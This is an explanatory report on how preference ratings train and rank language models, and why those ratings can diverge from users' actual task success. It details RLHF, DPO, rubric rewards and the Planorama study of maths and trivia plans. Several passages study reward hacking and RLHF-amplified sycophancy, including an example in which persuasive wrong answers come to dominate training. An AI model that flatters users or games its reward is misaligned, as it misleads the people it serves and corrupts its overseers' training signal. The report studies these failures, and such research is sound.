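# The gap between human preference ratings and task success in AI alignment

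## How preference ratings train and rank language models

A language model is a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next fragment across a very large body of writing. This gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but it does not yet reliably answer questions well. A further stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant. Much of post-training relies on preference ratings, which are people's judgements of the model's answers. People give these ratings by choosing between two answers, assigning a score, or clicking a thumbs up or down. Developers and the public also use such ratings to rank finished models.

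Using preference ratings to train and rank language models assumes that the answers people prefer are the ones that help them. To test this, researchers must also measure task success, which is the result of using an answer, such as solving the problem, finishing sooner or remembering a word the next day. Raters ordinarily just choose between two answers and move on to the next pair, so nobody finds out whether the chosen answer would have worked. How much this matters depends on how training uses the ratings.

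### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method for training language models on preference ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces much of it to research by Christiano and colleagues in 2017 and by Stiennon and colleagues a few years later.

To collect preference ratings, a developer samples two answers, y₁ and y₂, from the model for a prompt x, shows both to a person and records which one the person prefers. Many people each contribute a small part of the data. Each record shows which answer was preferred, but not by how much.

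The developer then fits a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a number r(x, y) and so predicts which answer people would prefer. The usual link between numbers and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

If two answers have equal rewards, the model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If the rewards differ by one point, it predicts that raters will choose the answer with the higher reward 73% of the time, and if they differ by two points, 88%. Only the differences matter, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change the predictions. Fitting the model means adjusting the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. After fitting, the reward model can score any number of new answers without the raters.

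In the last step the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved. The penalty weight β sets the price of moving. Developers want the penalty because the reward model learned from answers like those of the starting model, and its scores deserve less trust elsewhere. If π could take any form at all, the best solution would be the one that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use for their analysis (they write β for the inverse of the penalty weight):

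π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If an answer scores two points above a rival, its odds relative to that rival rise by a factor of about 7 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 0.5. Real training algorithms approximate this solution. Developers can also leave the model unchanged, sample N answers to each prompt and show the user the one with the highest reward, which likewise shifts what users see toward high-reward answers.

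Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Put that into the Bradley–Terry formula and the Z term, which is the same for both answers, cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log[π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)])

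The developer can now fit the language model itself to the recorded choices. Under the assumptions in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), DPO and RLHF produce the same model, so a fault in the ratings affects the model whichever method the developer uses.

Ranking uses the same statistics. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each language model one score.

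### Ratings beside automatic checks

As of 2026, post-training no longer relies on preference ratings alone. For mathematics and programming, developers can use a verifiable reward, which is a training signal from an automatic check such as a unit test or a known correct answer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the trade-off between reward models and automatic checks. Reward models apply almost anywhere, but they need preference data and their scores are hard to explain. Automatic checks are reliable but work only where a program can check the outcome.

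In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported training a reasoning model, R1-Zero, with only rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it left out a neural reward model because it had found that such models may invite reward hacking, in which the language model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. For its next generation, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the laboratory kept rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaced the conventional reward model with a generative one, which reasons in words before it scores an answer and uses rubrics to guide the grading. The language model in training also serves as this reward model, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and to answer at the same time, using what it calls a minimal set of human annotations.

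A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) describes a version in which a grader marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If the criteria have weights 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets only the first and last scores 4/6, or 0.67. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) treats rubrics as a complement to verifiable rewards. It cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

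It is unclear how typical DeepSeek's recipe is. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* cites other recent technical reports, including one from Xiaomi, as signs that rubric, generative and programmatic rewards matter in large-scale training, but human ratings may still play a bigger role at other laboratories. The new arrangement also still relies on people's opinions, through the annotations that anchor the grader and the choice of criteria and weights. Even when correctness can be checked, developers may also want to reward style, consistency or length, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reasonably calls the summed rubric score a proxy objective.

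A verifiable reward doesn't quite measure task success either. A unit test can show that the model's code runs, but not whether the programmer who asked for it finished sooner or understood what she was merging.

### Two readings of the assumption

"People prefer helpful answers" can be a definition or a claim about the world.

If a helpful answer is defined as the one the user prefers, there can be no gap between preference and helpfulness, and an experiment that finds preferred answers doing worse on some task shows only that users care about something other than the task. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the views behind this definition "preferentist" and rejects them, but also sets out their foundations. Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences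 obey certain axioms of rationality behaves as if maximising a numerical utility, which makes a reward function seem the natural thing to learn. Harsanyi added a result for groups. If every person and the AI system obey those axioms, and the system must prefer whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. A simpler argument is that a wedding toast has no correct version, so if the person giving it prefers version A, it is hard to see who else could judge version B more helpful.

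On the other reading, a rating is evidence of helpfulness, and evidence can mislead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for this reading on the grounds that people who label data for RLHF mostly judge answers against a standard the developer sets, such as how well an answer follows the instructions, rather than choosing answers for their own use. Such ratings, they write, are "simply information as to what we truly care about". Preferences also change as people learn more, so it is odd to treat the preference of one moment as final.

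An intermediate view keeps preference as the standard but counts only informed preferences, meaning what the user would prefer if they knew the relevant facts. Someone who holds the first reading can then accept that a rating may be wrong, because a person who learns that the code did not run may take the rating back. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution because it accounts for new information but not for people whose values change for reasons other than learning.

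When the user has stated a goal, it seems better to read ratings as evidence. Someone who asked for a bug fix and got a pleasant explanation of the wrong bug would not usually say that it helped. But the paper's standard is the ideal of a good assistant, which includes respecting the user's autonomy and values, so task success is only part of what a rating might be evidence for. The paper also accepts that a single reward number can work in narrow settings such as travel planning and mathematics homework, where people readily trade correctness against verbosity. A gap between ratings and task success in tasks that narrow would need an explanation other than the general limits of reward numbers.

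What people say they want can differ from what they choose, so anyone using the definitional reading must also specify which of the two counts as preference. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 professionals to compare email situations and pick the one in which they would rather have an AI draft the reply. The 16 situations varied in urgency, the effort of composing a reply, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Across 750 comparisons, effort predicted the choices (a rank correlation of 0.60 with how strongly people wanted help) and urgency did not (about zero). Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing and in 66% of their reflections at the end.

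Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, but that is an overstatement because the stated ranks were nearly tied, at 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort. The effect of urgency also seemed to depend on other features of the situation. People wanted help more with urgent routine emails than with urgent novel ones, though with only 16 situations the interactions were not statistically significant. Weights taken from people's stated rankings predicted 57.7% of choices correctly, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights taken from behaviour. Part of the behavioural weights' lead may be built in, since they come from the participants' own choices. The study examined when people want help, not which answer serves them better, but it shows that asking people what they value and watching them choose can yield different training targets.

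### Three ways for ratings to miss task success

Raters looking for the answer that works can pick one that doesn't, perhaps because a wrong proof can look as tidy as a right one and they don't have time to check it. Random errors do limited harm, since fitting a reward model to many choices averages them out, but systematic errors become part of the reward. Shapira and colleagues show that if raters reliably favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model can come to score agreement above correction, and optimisation then amplifies this bias. This is one way models become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism.

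A rater can also judge responses correctly but want something other than task success. A student may prefer a finished solution to a hint, even though she knows the hint would teach her the method. More time and better tools would help a rater who misjudges, but they would not change this student's choice. If preference defines helpfulness, her choice is not a failure, because she got what she wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give another example, in which most users might say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. That answer could accurately reflect what they would enjoy but be a poor guide to what they would endorse all things considered.

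The remaining failure comes from pooling people who differ, and it can occur even when no rater is mistaken or wayward. In the model of Gölz and colleagues, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(κ(u(y₁) − u(y₂))), where κ sets how sharply choices follow utility. (They write β; this report uses κ to distinguish it from the penalty weight.) Because σ is S-shaped, choices underrepresent strong preferences. At κ = 5, a user with a utility gap of 0.1 picks the better answer 62% of the time, 12 points above an even split. A user with a gap of 1, ten times as large, picks it 99% of the time, which is 49 points above an even split and only about four times the shift.

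Suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At κ = 5, the minority almost always chooses A and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly, so the data don't distinguish A from the rest. But A's average utility is 0.20, while that of any other answer is 0.08. A method that has only one comparison from each user can only guess, and if there are many answers, it will nearly always choose one whose average utility is lower than A's by a factor of 2.5.

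Gölz and colleagues define the distortion of a training method as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the method delivers. With one comparison per user, and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

which is 2.53 at κ = 5. RLHF and DPO do worse. For large κ their distortion is at least about κ even without a penalty for drift. With the penalty it can grow exponentially in κ, in cases where raters mostly compared answers that the starting model rarely gives. The reason is that a single set of rewards cannot fit everyone's choices at once, so the fit sacrifices accuracy on pairs that raters seldom saw, and the penalty may then force the model to choose within just such a pair. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no rival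 mix beats on average, and it attains the bound. Gölz and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

These are worst cases, with populations built to be as difficult as possible. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, report a smaller loss with real preferences. They took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training and measured the outcome on held-out ratings. For the worst-served group, the best single mix of coffees was worth 1.28 times what Nash learning delivered. When the trained system could serve different groups differently, the ratio fell to 1.08. There is less room for this kind of loss in mathematics, where a question has the same correct answer for everybody, than in coffee, where tastes differ a great deal, though a beginner and an expert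 may still need different explanations of the same answer.

### How much task value a higher reward buys

Suppose that ratings track task success, but loosely. How much does a model gain in success when training raises its reward?

Take one prompt and write q for the task value of an answer, for instance the chance that a person who uses it succeeds. Answers sampled from the starting model vary in r and in q. Let the two be jointly Gaussian (bell-shaped, with a straight-line relation between them), with standard deviations s_r and s_q and correlation ρ. Training reweights the answers by exp(r/β). For Gaussian variables with means m_r and m_q,

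log E[exp(a·r + b·q)] = a·m_r + b·m_q + ½(a²·s_r² + 2ab·Cov(r, q) + b²·s_q²)

The slope of this expression in b, taken at b = 0 and a = 1/β, is the mean of q after training. It equals m_q + Cov(r, q)/β. So training shifts mean task value by Cov(r, q)/β, and the same step for r gives a shift in mean reward of s_r²/β. Dividing one by the other removes β:

(gain in q)/s_q = ρ · (gain in r)/s_r

A reward gain of one standard deviation, which training reaches when β equals s_r, raises task value by ρ standard deviations. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result: for any bounded property of answers, training changes its average by the covariance of that property with exp(r/β) under the starting model, divided by Z. When the penalty is heavy, this is close to the property's covariance with the reward, divided by β. In the Gaussian case, this simpler formula is exact for task value at every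 β.

Studies rarely report ρ. Many report or imply pairwise agreement, the share of answer pairs in which two signals pick the same winner, where 50% is chance. For Gaussian variables there is a standard conversion. Draw two answers at random and take their difference in r and their difference in q. Geometrically, the two differences behave like the shadows of one random arrow on two axes that meet at an angle θ with cos θ = ρ. The shadows have opposite signs when the arrow falls into one of two wedges, which happens with probability θ/π. Hence

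agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, or ρ = sin(π · (agreement − 1/2))

| Pairwise agreement | Correlation ρ | Task value bought by one standard deviation of reward |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.16 | −0.16 standard deviations |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.81 |

An agreement of 55% therefore means a correlation of about 0.16. If the success rates of answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, raising the reward by one standard deviation adds about 1.6 points to the success rate. Applying this to a real study requires that the pairs be random draws from the starting model, and noise in either measurement pulls agreement towards 50%. A reward model fitted to thousands of choices is less noisy than a single person's choice, so 55% agreement on individual votes may understate the correlation between the fitted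 reward and success. However, the reward model also makes errors of its own.

The covariance can also be negative, even when raters do recognise quality. A surface feature is a property visible without using the answer, such as length, formatting or confident tone. Let f be length, and let q and f both have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose raters reward real value but are twice as impressed by length, so that r = q + 2f, and suppose that on this task long answers bury the step that matters, so that q and f have a correlation of −0.6. Then

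Cov(r, q) = 1 + 2 × (−0.6) = −0.2

The standard deviation of r is about 1.61, so ρ is about −0.12 and pairwise agreement is 46%. For each standard deviation of reward, training makes answers 0.87 standard deviations longer and 0.12 standard deviations less useful. This can happen without any rater disliking useful answers. If the correlation between length and value were −0.4, the covariance would be +0.2, and training on the same raters' preferences would improve the model.

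The Gaussian assumption is least reliable at the extremes, which strong optimisation favours. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few rare answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are correct and get a reward of 1. Of the wrong answers, 99 in 100 get 0, but one in 100 is so persuasive that it gets 10. Correct answers still get a higher average reward, 1 against 0.1. With a heavy penalty, β = 10, the share of wrong answers falls from 50% to 48%, as the averages suggest. At β = 1 it rises to 99%, because the persuasive errors are weighted by exp(10), about 22,000, and outweigh all the other answers. A correlation measured on ordinary answers would not have predicted this rise.

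Task success is also often binary, and a success rate cannot keep rising linearly past 100%. Where the starting model already gives nearly the same kind of answer every time, training has little variation to work on. The covariance is also specific to each prompt. It can be positive for questions raters can check and negative for those they cannot, so an average over both kinds would misrepresent each.

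## Plans for maths and trivia questions: the preferred and the useful

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people prefer the plans that help them. A plan is a set of step-by-step instructions for solving a problem. For a question about where the first tsar was born, the first step might be to find out who the first tsar was. The researchers had people choose between two plans, gave them one of the two at random and measured how well they did with it.

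A plan leaves the user to work out the answer. If an assistant gave the answer outright, the user could succeed by copying it, and a study would measure little more than the assistant's accuracy. Balepur and colleagues therefore told the models that wrote the plans not to reveal any intermediate or final answers.

### Choosing a plan and following one

The study used 150 maths and 150 trivia questions. The maths questions came from GSM8k, a collection of school word problems, and nearly all the trivia questions came from MQuAKE, whose questions require several linked facts. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, had answered wrongly without a plan. They then reviewed the questions twice by hand, since many had been hard only because of ambiguous wording or a wrong recorded answer.

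GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen-2 72B and Llama 3 405B wrote the plans. For each question, one model wrote both plans in a single reply. The prompt asked for two different approaches, each accurate and as fast as possible. The researchers also checked the plans by hand.

The 126 participants came from university courses and online forums. They earned course credit or a dollar per question, and the twelve who did best on accuracy and speed got another $50. In the study's web interface, Planorama, participants read each question with both plans and picked the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or declared a tie. Planorama then assigned one of the two plans at random and showed it one step at a time. Participants had a calculator for maths and a web search for trivia. They could keep trying for 180 seconds, but only a correct first answer counted towards accuracy.

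Participants predicted which plan would help them rather than saying which they liked. If they didn't choose the more useful plan, they probably misjudged it, unlike the student who prefers a finished solution to a hint because they want something other than success. Random assignment also matters because, if participants had followed the plan they chose, stronger problem-solvers might have favoured one kind of plan and made it look better than it was.

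The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 runs, about 19 comparisons per pair of plans and seven runs per plan. Their appendix gives higher averages for the runs, nine per plan in maths and eight in trivia. A third of the participants made no comparisons and could switch plans instead, which they rarely did. Their accuracy and speed looked similar to everyone else's, so comparing the plans first doesn't seem to have changed how well people did on average.

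### One score for accuracy and time

To determine which of two plans was more useful, the researchers needed an outcome label, meaning a judgment based on measured success rather than opinion. With only about seven runs per plan, comparing average results could be misleading because one plan might happen to go to stronger users. The same person couldn't try both plans, because she would know the answer after the first.

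Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each exam item from the same set of results. Here an item is a question together with one of its plans. Write θⱼ for the skill of user j, dᵢ for the difficulty of item i and gᵢ for its discrimination, which is how sharply success on the item depends on skill. (The paper uses β and γ for the last two.) Then

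P(user j answers item i correctly) = σ(gᵢ · (θⱼ − dᵢ))

The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula, applied here to a user and an item instead of two competing answers. A user whose skill equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time.

Suppose g = 1. A user of skill 0.5 follows a plan of difficulty −0.5, and a user of skill 1.5 follows the rival plan, of difficulty 0.5. Both succeed 73% of the time, so a comparison of averages would rate the plans equal. The item response model can separate them because it is also fitted to both users' results on many other questions. Those results imply that the stronger user should succeed more than 73% of the time, so the model assigns the shortfall to the plan's difficulty.

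Time gets a similar equation, on a logarithmic scale:

log(time of user j on item i) ~ Normal(μ + hᵢ · (eᵢ − θⱼ), τ²)

Here μ is a baseline, τ is the spread, and eᵢ and hᵢ are the item's difficulty and discrimination for time. Skill now has a minus sign because better users finish sooner. The researchers used only the times from correct answers, because someone who fails slowly may have been either confused or persistent.

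A single underlying difficulty Dᵢ joins the two equations:

dᵢ = m · Dᵢ + b and eᵢ = m′ · Dᵢ + b′, where m and m′ are positive

A plan gets a low D if people using it tended to answer correctly and quickly relative to their skill. Both items in a pair contain the same question, so any difference in D comes from the plans. The plan with the lower D counts as more useful.

The researchers estimated all these quantities with five separate runs of a statistical sampler, and all five agreed on the more useful plan in every pair. This shows that the estimation had settled, but not that a new group of users would have produced the same labels, because every run used the same data. When the researchers fitted the model to the first 80% of each user's history and predicted the rest, the fit dropped by about 5% for accuracy and about 75% for time.

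The equations also allow an item's discrimination to be negative, in which case a lower difficulty would mean a worse plan. This is probably a minor problem, because plans' estimated usefulness generally rose with accuracy and fell with time, and labels based on plain averages led to similar overall results.

### How often the preferred plan was the useful one

The plan that most users preferred was the more useful one in 52.0% of pairs of plans for maths questions and 55.7% of pairs for trivia questions, compared with 50% for random guessing.

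The researchers also used language models to compare the same pairs of plans in three ways. They asked GPT-4o which plan would help a person more, showing it each pair in both orders and recording a tie if its answer changed. They scored the plans with six reward models that had done well on the RewardBench benchmark. They also built a GPT-4o agent that repeatedly reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, and had it follow each plan to see which worked better for it. The table gives pairwise agreement in per cent, with ties counting as half.

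| Signal | Users' preference, maths | Users' preference, trivia | More useful plan, maths | More useful plan, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preference | – | – | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 67.3 | 68.7 | 58.7 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o agent's results | 55.3 | 49.0 | 57.3 | 62.7 |
| QRM | 60.0 | 65.7 | 56.0 | 51.3 |
| GRM | 53.3 | 64.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 |
| Skywork | 66.7 | 66.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
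| Nemotron | 54.0 | 59.7 | 60.0 | 50.7 |
| InternLM2 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 57.3 | 52.7 |
| ArmoRM | 56.7 | 59.7 | 56.7 | 52.0 |

No signal reached 63% agreement with the more useful plan. Balepur and colleagues conclude that the assumption that preferences reflect helpfulness "completely fails" for their plans. They also say that reward models predict preference better than usefulness. The difference is clear for trivia, where the six reward models match users' preferences in 63% of pairs on average and the more useful plan in 52%. In maths, the averages are nearly the same, at 58% and 56%.

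The reward models did worst at predicting which plan would help the GPT-4o agent. In both subjects, every model agreed with the agent's results on 35% to 43% of pairs, so choosing plans at random would have worked better for this agent. The reward models agreed with one another on 73% to 91% of pairs, so the six results are not independent. In trivia, a plausible reason for the below-chance agreement is that the reward models tended to prefer plans with more steps, while the agent tended to do worse with them. This resembles the earlier example of raters who reward length.

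The researchers tested whether users disagree about plans because each person picks the one that suits them, even if the majority's choice is wrong for many. They compared how users did when randomly assigned the plan they had picked with how they did when randomly assigned the one they had rejected. Accuracy and speed rarely differed, so a model that learned each user's taste in plans would not have closed the gap.

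The result depends somewhat on how usefulness is defined. For maths, users' preferences matched the plan with the higher accuracy in 49.7% of pairs and the faster plan in 61.3%. For trivia, the figures were 53.0% and 56.3%. With 150 pairs, the maths figure for speed is nearly three standard errors above chance. It is only one of several comparisons in the appendix, but it fits with users' liking for short plans and suggests that they could partly tell which maths plan would be quicker, though not which would lead to the right answer.

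### Why users misjudged the plans

Users preferred shorter plans. The researchers measured five surface features of each plan: number of steps, words per step, overlap with the question's wording, variety of vocabulary and readability. They used the differences between the two plans to predict which one people preferred and which was more useful. Each additional step reduced a plan's lead in the share of votes by 0.12 in maths and 0.08 in trivia. Users also liked trivia plans that repeated words from the question and maths plans with a small, repetitive vocabulary, perhaps because "find x, find y" looks orderly.

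These features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in users' preferences and 37% to 58% in the models' preferences, after adjustment for the number of features. They explained none of the variation in plans' usefulness to users in maths and 5% in trivia. Part of this contrast may arise because the measure of usefulness is noisy, which limits how much of it any features can explain. In trivia, shorter plans did help users, so their preference for brevity was a reasonable but weak guide to usefulness.

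To see what else misled people, the researchers read all 129 pairs in which most users had preferred the less useful plan. Some flaws appeared only when somebody tried the plan. One question asked for the country that originated the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team. The preferred plan had users look for the country in one step, which seems efficient, but when one user typed that step in as a single search, the tool returned an unhelpful page called "Super Smash". The other plan had users search first for the sport and then for its country of origin, and everyone who followed it answered correctly. To spot the problem by comparing the plans, a reader would have had to predict what the search would return.

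The wording of the plans affected accuracy on a question about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. One plan told users to find his "major films" and the other told them to find his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second, but five of them searched for that phrase and reached the page for *John Carter*, a famous flop. Accuracy was 67% with the preferred plan and 100% with the other.

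A maths example shows the pull of a familiar method. A basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, and in each game she makes four free throws, worth one point each, and five two-point shots. How many three-point shots does she average per game? The preferred plan works with totals for the season:

345 − 4 × 15 − 5 × 2 × 15 = 135 points from three-point shots; 135 / 3 = 45 shots; 45 / 15 = 3 per game

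The rival plan starts by dividing by the number of games:

345 / 15 = 23 points per game; 23 − 4 − 10 = 9 points from three-point shots; 9 / 3 = 3 per game

Both plans are correct, but 30% of users succeeded with the first and 100% with the second, which keeps the numbers small and needs fewer multiplications. Balepur and colleagues suggest that users chose the first because common advice is to sum before dividing. Their own summary of that plan skips the division by three and gives 45 as the result of the subtraction, so the calculation does seem easy to get wrong.

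These explanations are the researchers' interpretations of cases they selected after the fact. With so few runs per plan, some of the 129 mismatches must be due to chance. The difference between 67% and 100% in the Stanton example could be due to three people's bad luck, although the searches that led to *John Carter* make that explanation more credible.

### Correct plans that did not help

The researchers examined 100 failed runs on the least useful plans, by users and by the GPT-4o agent, to see whether errors in the plans had caused the failures. Developers could fix such errors with verifiable rewards and ignore preferences. Most runs failed because the user or agent carried out correct steps badly.

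In one case, the plan was to multiply the number of letters in Jessica's name by the cost per bracelet, and the user calculated 6 × 2 instead of 7 × 2. Other failures came from the wording. One plan had users subtract the number of spots on Jean's upper torso from an earlier result "to find the spots on her sides", which they read as one calculation instead of two. Other plans were wrong. One divided the average number of branches by the average height of the trees, when the question required the average of each tree's own ratio.

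The finding supports the view that a correct plan can still be hard to use, but it doesn't establish that these plans caused the mistakes. People miscount letters whatever plan they follow, and a plan may rank among the least useful partly because careless users happened to receive it. Comparing these failures with those on the most useful plans would help distinguish mistakes the plans caused from mistakes users would have made anyway.

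*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides better evidence that correctness is not enough. It measured how often a model alone correctly answered each of 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark, and how often people did so after chatting with that model. GPT-4o alone was 25 percentage points more accurate on average than Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. When people used the models, the difference shrank to nine points, or to five if they had first attempted the question on their own.

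In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Users often left out part of the question when they typed it, so the model answered a slightly different one. But people also sometimes caught the model's mistakes, which were more common with the smaller model. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy on its own and the accuracy of people using it was only 0.45 or 0.46. Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if the two had differed only by sampling noise.

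A theoretical paper, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), offers one explanation for such losses. In its model, a person combines her own evidence with the AI's. If she weighs both rationally, she never does worse than either source alone. But if she misjudges how much the two overlap, or trusts the AI too much or too little, a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate. In the paper's analysis, GPT-4o would do better without the person, and a decision rule that corrected her trust would recover about 2.6 points of accuracy.

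*ChatBench* shows that a developer who checked the model's answers instead of using preference ratings would still have only a proxy for what people achieve with those answers. It is not evidence about how well preferences track success, because it did not ask users to choose between answers.

### How much 300 pairs can show

The near-chance agreement in Planorama is only weak evidence that users are guessing. With 150 pairs, a percentage near 50 has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 150), or about 4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 60% for maths and from about 48% to 64% for trivia. Pooling maths and trivia gives 53.8%, with an interval from 48.2% to 59.5%. These data are consistent both with users guessing and with users being right 59% of the time.

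Some of the other signals clearly did better than chance. The GPT-4o agent's results matched the more useful plan in 60% of all 300 pairs, about three and a half standard errors above 50%. The GPT-4o judge reached 57.5%, two and a half standard errors above. Balepur and colleagues say the judge slightly beat the users, which may be true, but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

The outcome label is also noisy. Suppose one plan leads to success 80% of the time and its rival 70%, and seven people try each. The better plan then has more successes 55% of the time, and the two tie 22% of the time. If a coin flip breaks ties, the label is correct for 66% of pairs, so even a judge who always recognised the better plan would match it only about two thirds of the time. With nine runs per plan, the label would be correct for 68% of pairs. If the true success rates were 80% and 75%,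 it would be correct for less than 60%.

Noise of this kind pulls every agreement figure towards 50%. If a judge picks the truly better plan with probability p, and the label is right with probability ℓ independently of the judge's errors, then

observed agreement − ½ = 2 · (p − ½) · (ℓ − ½)

With ℓ = 0.66, the observed 52.0% in maths corresponds to a true p of about 56%, and the 55.7% in trivia to about 67%. These corrected values have even wider intervals than the raw ones. The study's real labels should be somewhat better than this simple count of successes, because they also use times and correct for skill. The trivia labels must be informative, because the agent matched them in 62.7% of pairs, and no signal can match a label more often than the label is right, except by luck.

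*ChatBench* reports a noise ceiling, the correlation to expect if noise were the only thing lowering it. For Planorama, one could split each plan's users in half, derive a label from each half and count how often the two labels agree. This would take little work because the data are public, but each half would have only three or four runs per plan.

The finding that users did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had picked doesn't depend on the label, because it compares their actual accuracy and speed. Noise makes this comparison less precise but doesn't shrink the expected difference, which is small when the two plans are close in quality. If one plan is better by 10 points and users recognise it 67% of the time, the plans they pick should do better by (2 × 0.67 − 1) × 10, or 3.4 points. If two thirds of the 4,388 runs came from users who had first made a choice,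 and accuracy was around 85%, a 95% interval for the difference within one subject would be nearly 4 points wide on each side. The study could therefore easily have missed an advantage of 3.4 points but not a large one, and ruling out a large advantage is more useful to a developer deciding whether to collect preferences on plans like these.

The two plans in each pair were probably similar in quality. One model wrote both in a single reply, with instructions to make each fast and accurate, and the researchers then checked them. Users who compared plans had also read both before following one, so a user with the worse plan could borrow an idea from the better one. That could narrow the gap between the plans' results without changing average performance, and the study's check on the comparison step examined only the average. The better and worse plans differed in accuracy and time, but the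 researchers had sorted them by measured results, which creates a difference even between identical plans. With seven runs each and a true success rate of 80% for both, the plan that happened to do better would lead by about 16 percentage points on average.

Users could recognise a bad plan when the difference was large. As an attention check, the study included comparisons in which one plan was plainly wrong, and it removed the seven people who failed these or a similar check during the runs. The low agreement therefore applies to pairs of competent plans. In a study that mixed good plans with poor ones, preferences would surely predict success much better.

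Close pairs are realistic, however. In ordinary RLHF, both answers also come from one model, and as that model improves, fewer pairs include an obviously bad answer.

It is also unclear how much plans affect the success of agents that follow them. *The Default Trap* (2026) gave language-model agents plans that told them which information to look up first. In two customer-service settings, retail and airline, the plans nearly always controlled the agents' first choice, yet success rates changed by between −6.7 and +5.1 points, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. People following maths plans differ from these agents in that they may not know how to begin.

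### Later evidence and the authors' own limits

As of October 2026 there seems to be no direct replication of Planorama with newer models, but later work bears on parts of it. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that reward models they did not test might agree more closely with what helps users. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2, the successor to one of their six reward models, on answers that did or did not draw on a user's stored memories. The model predicted the users' own choices only 52.9% of the time. It picked the answer that used the memories in 81% of comparisons, while the users did so in 45%. This study measured preference and not success, so it found a failure to predict what users prefer, whereas Planorama found a failure to predict what helps them. In Planorama, the older Skywork model matched users' preferences in about two thirds of pairs.

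*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada et al., 2026), which shares a lead author with the Planorama study, reports a similar weakness in model judges. The researchers built a research assistant that tailors its reports to a scientist's publications, and interviewed 21 users for 90 minutes each. The users were satisfied with 73% of its output. Language models asked to predict these satisfaction ratings never did better than always guessing the most common one. They also missed nine kinds of error that the interviews revealed, such as overstating a user's expertise. The interviews did not address whether the satisfied users did better research.

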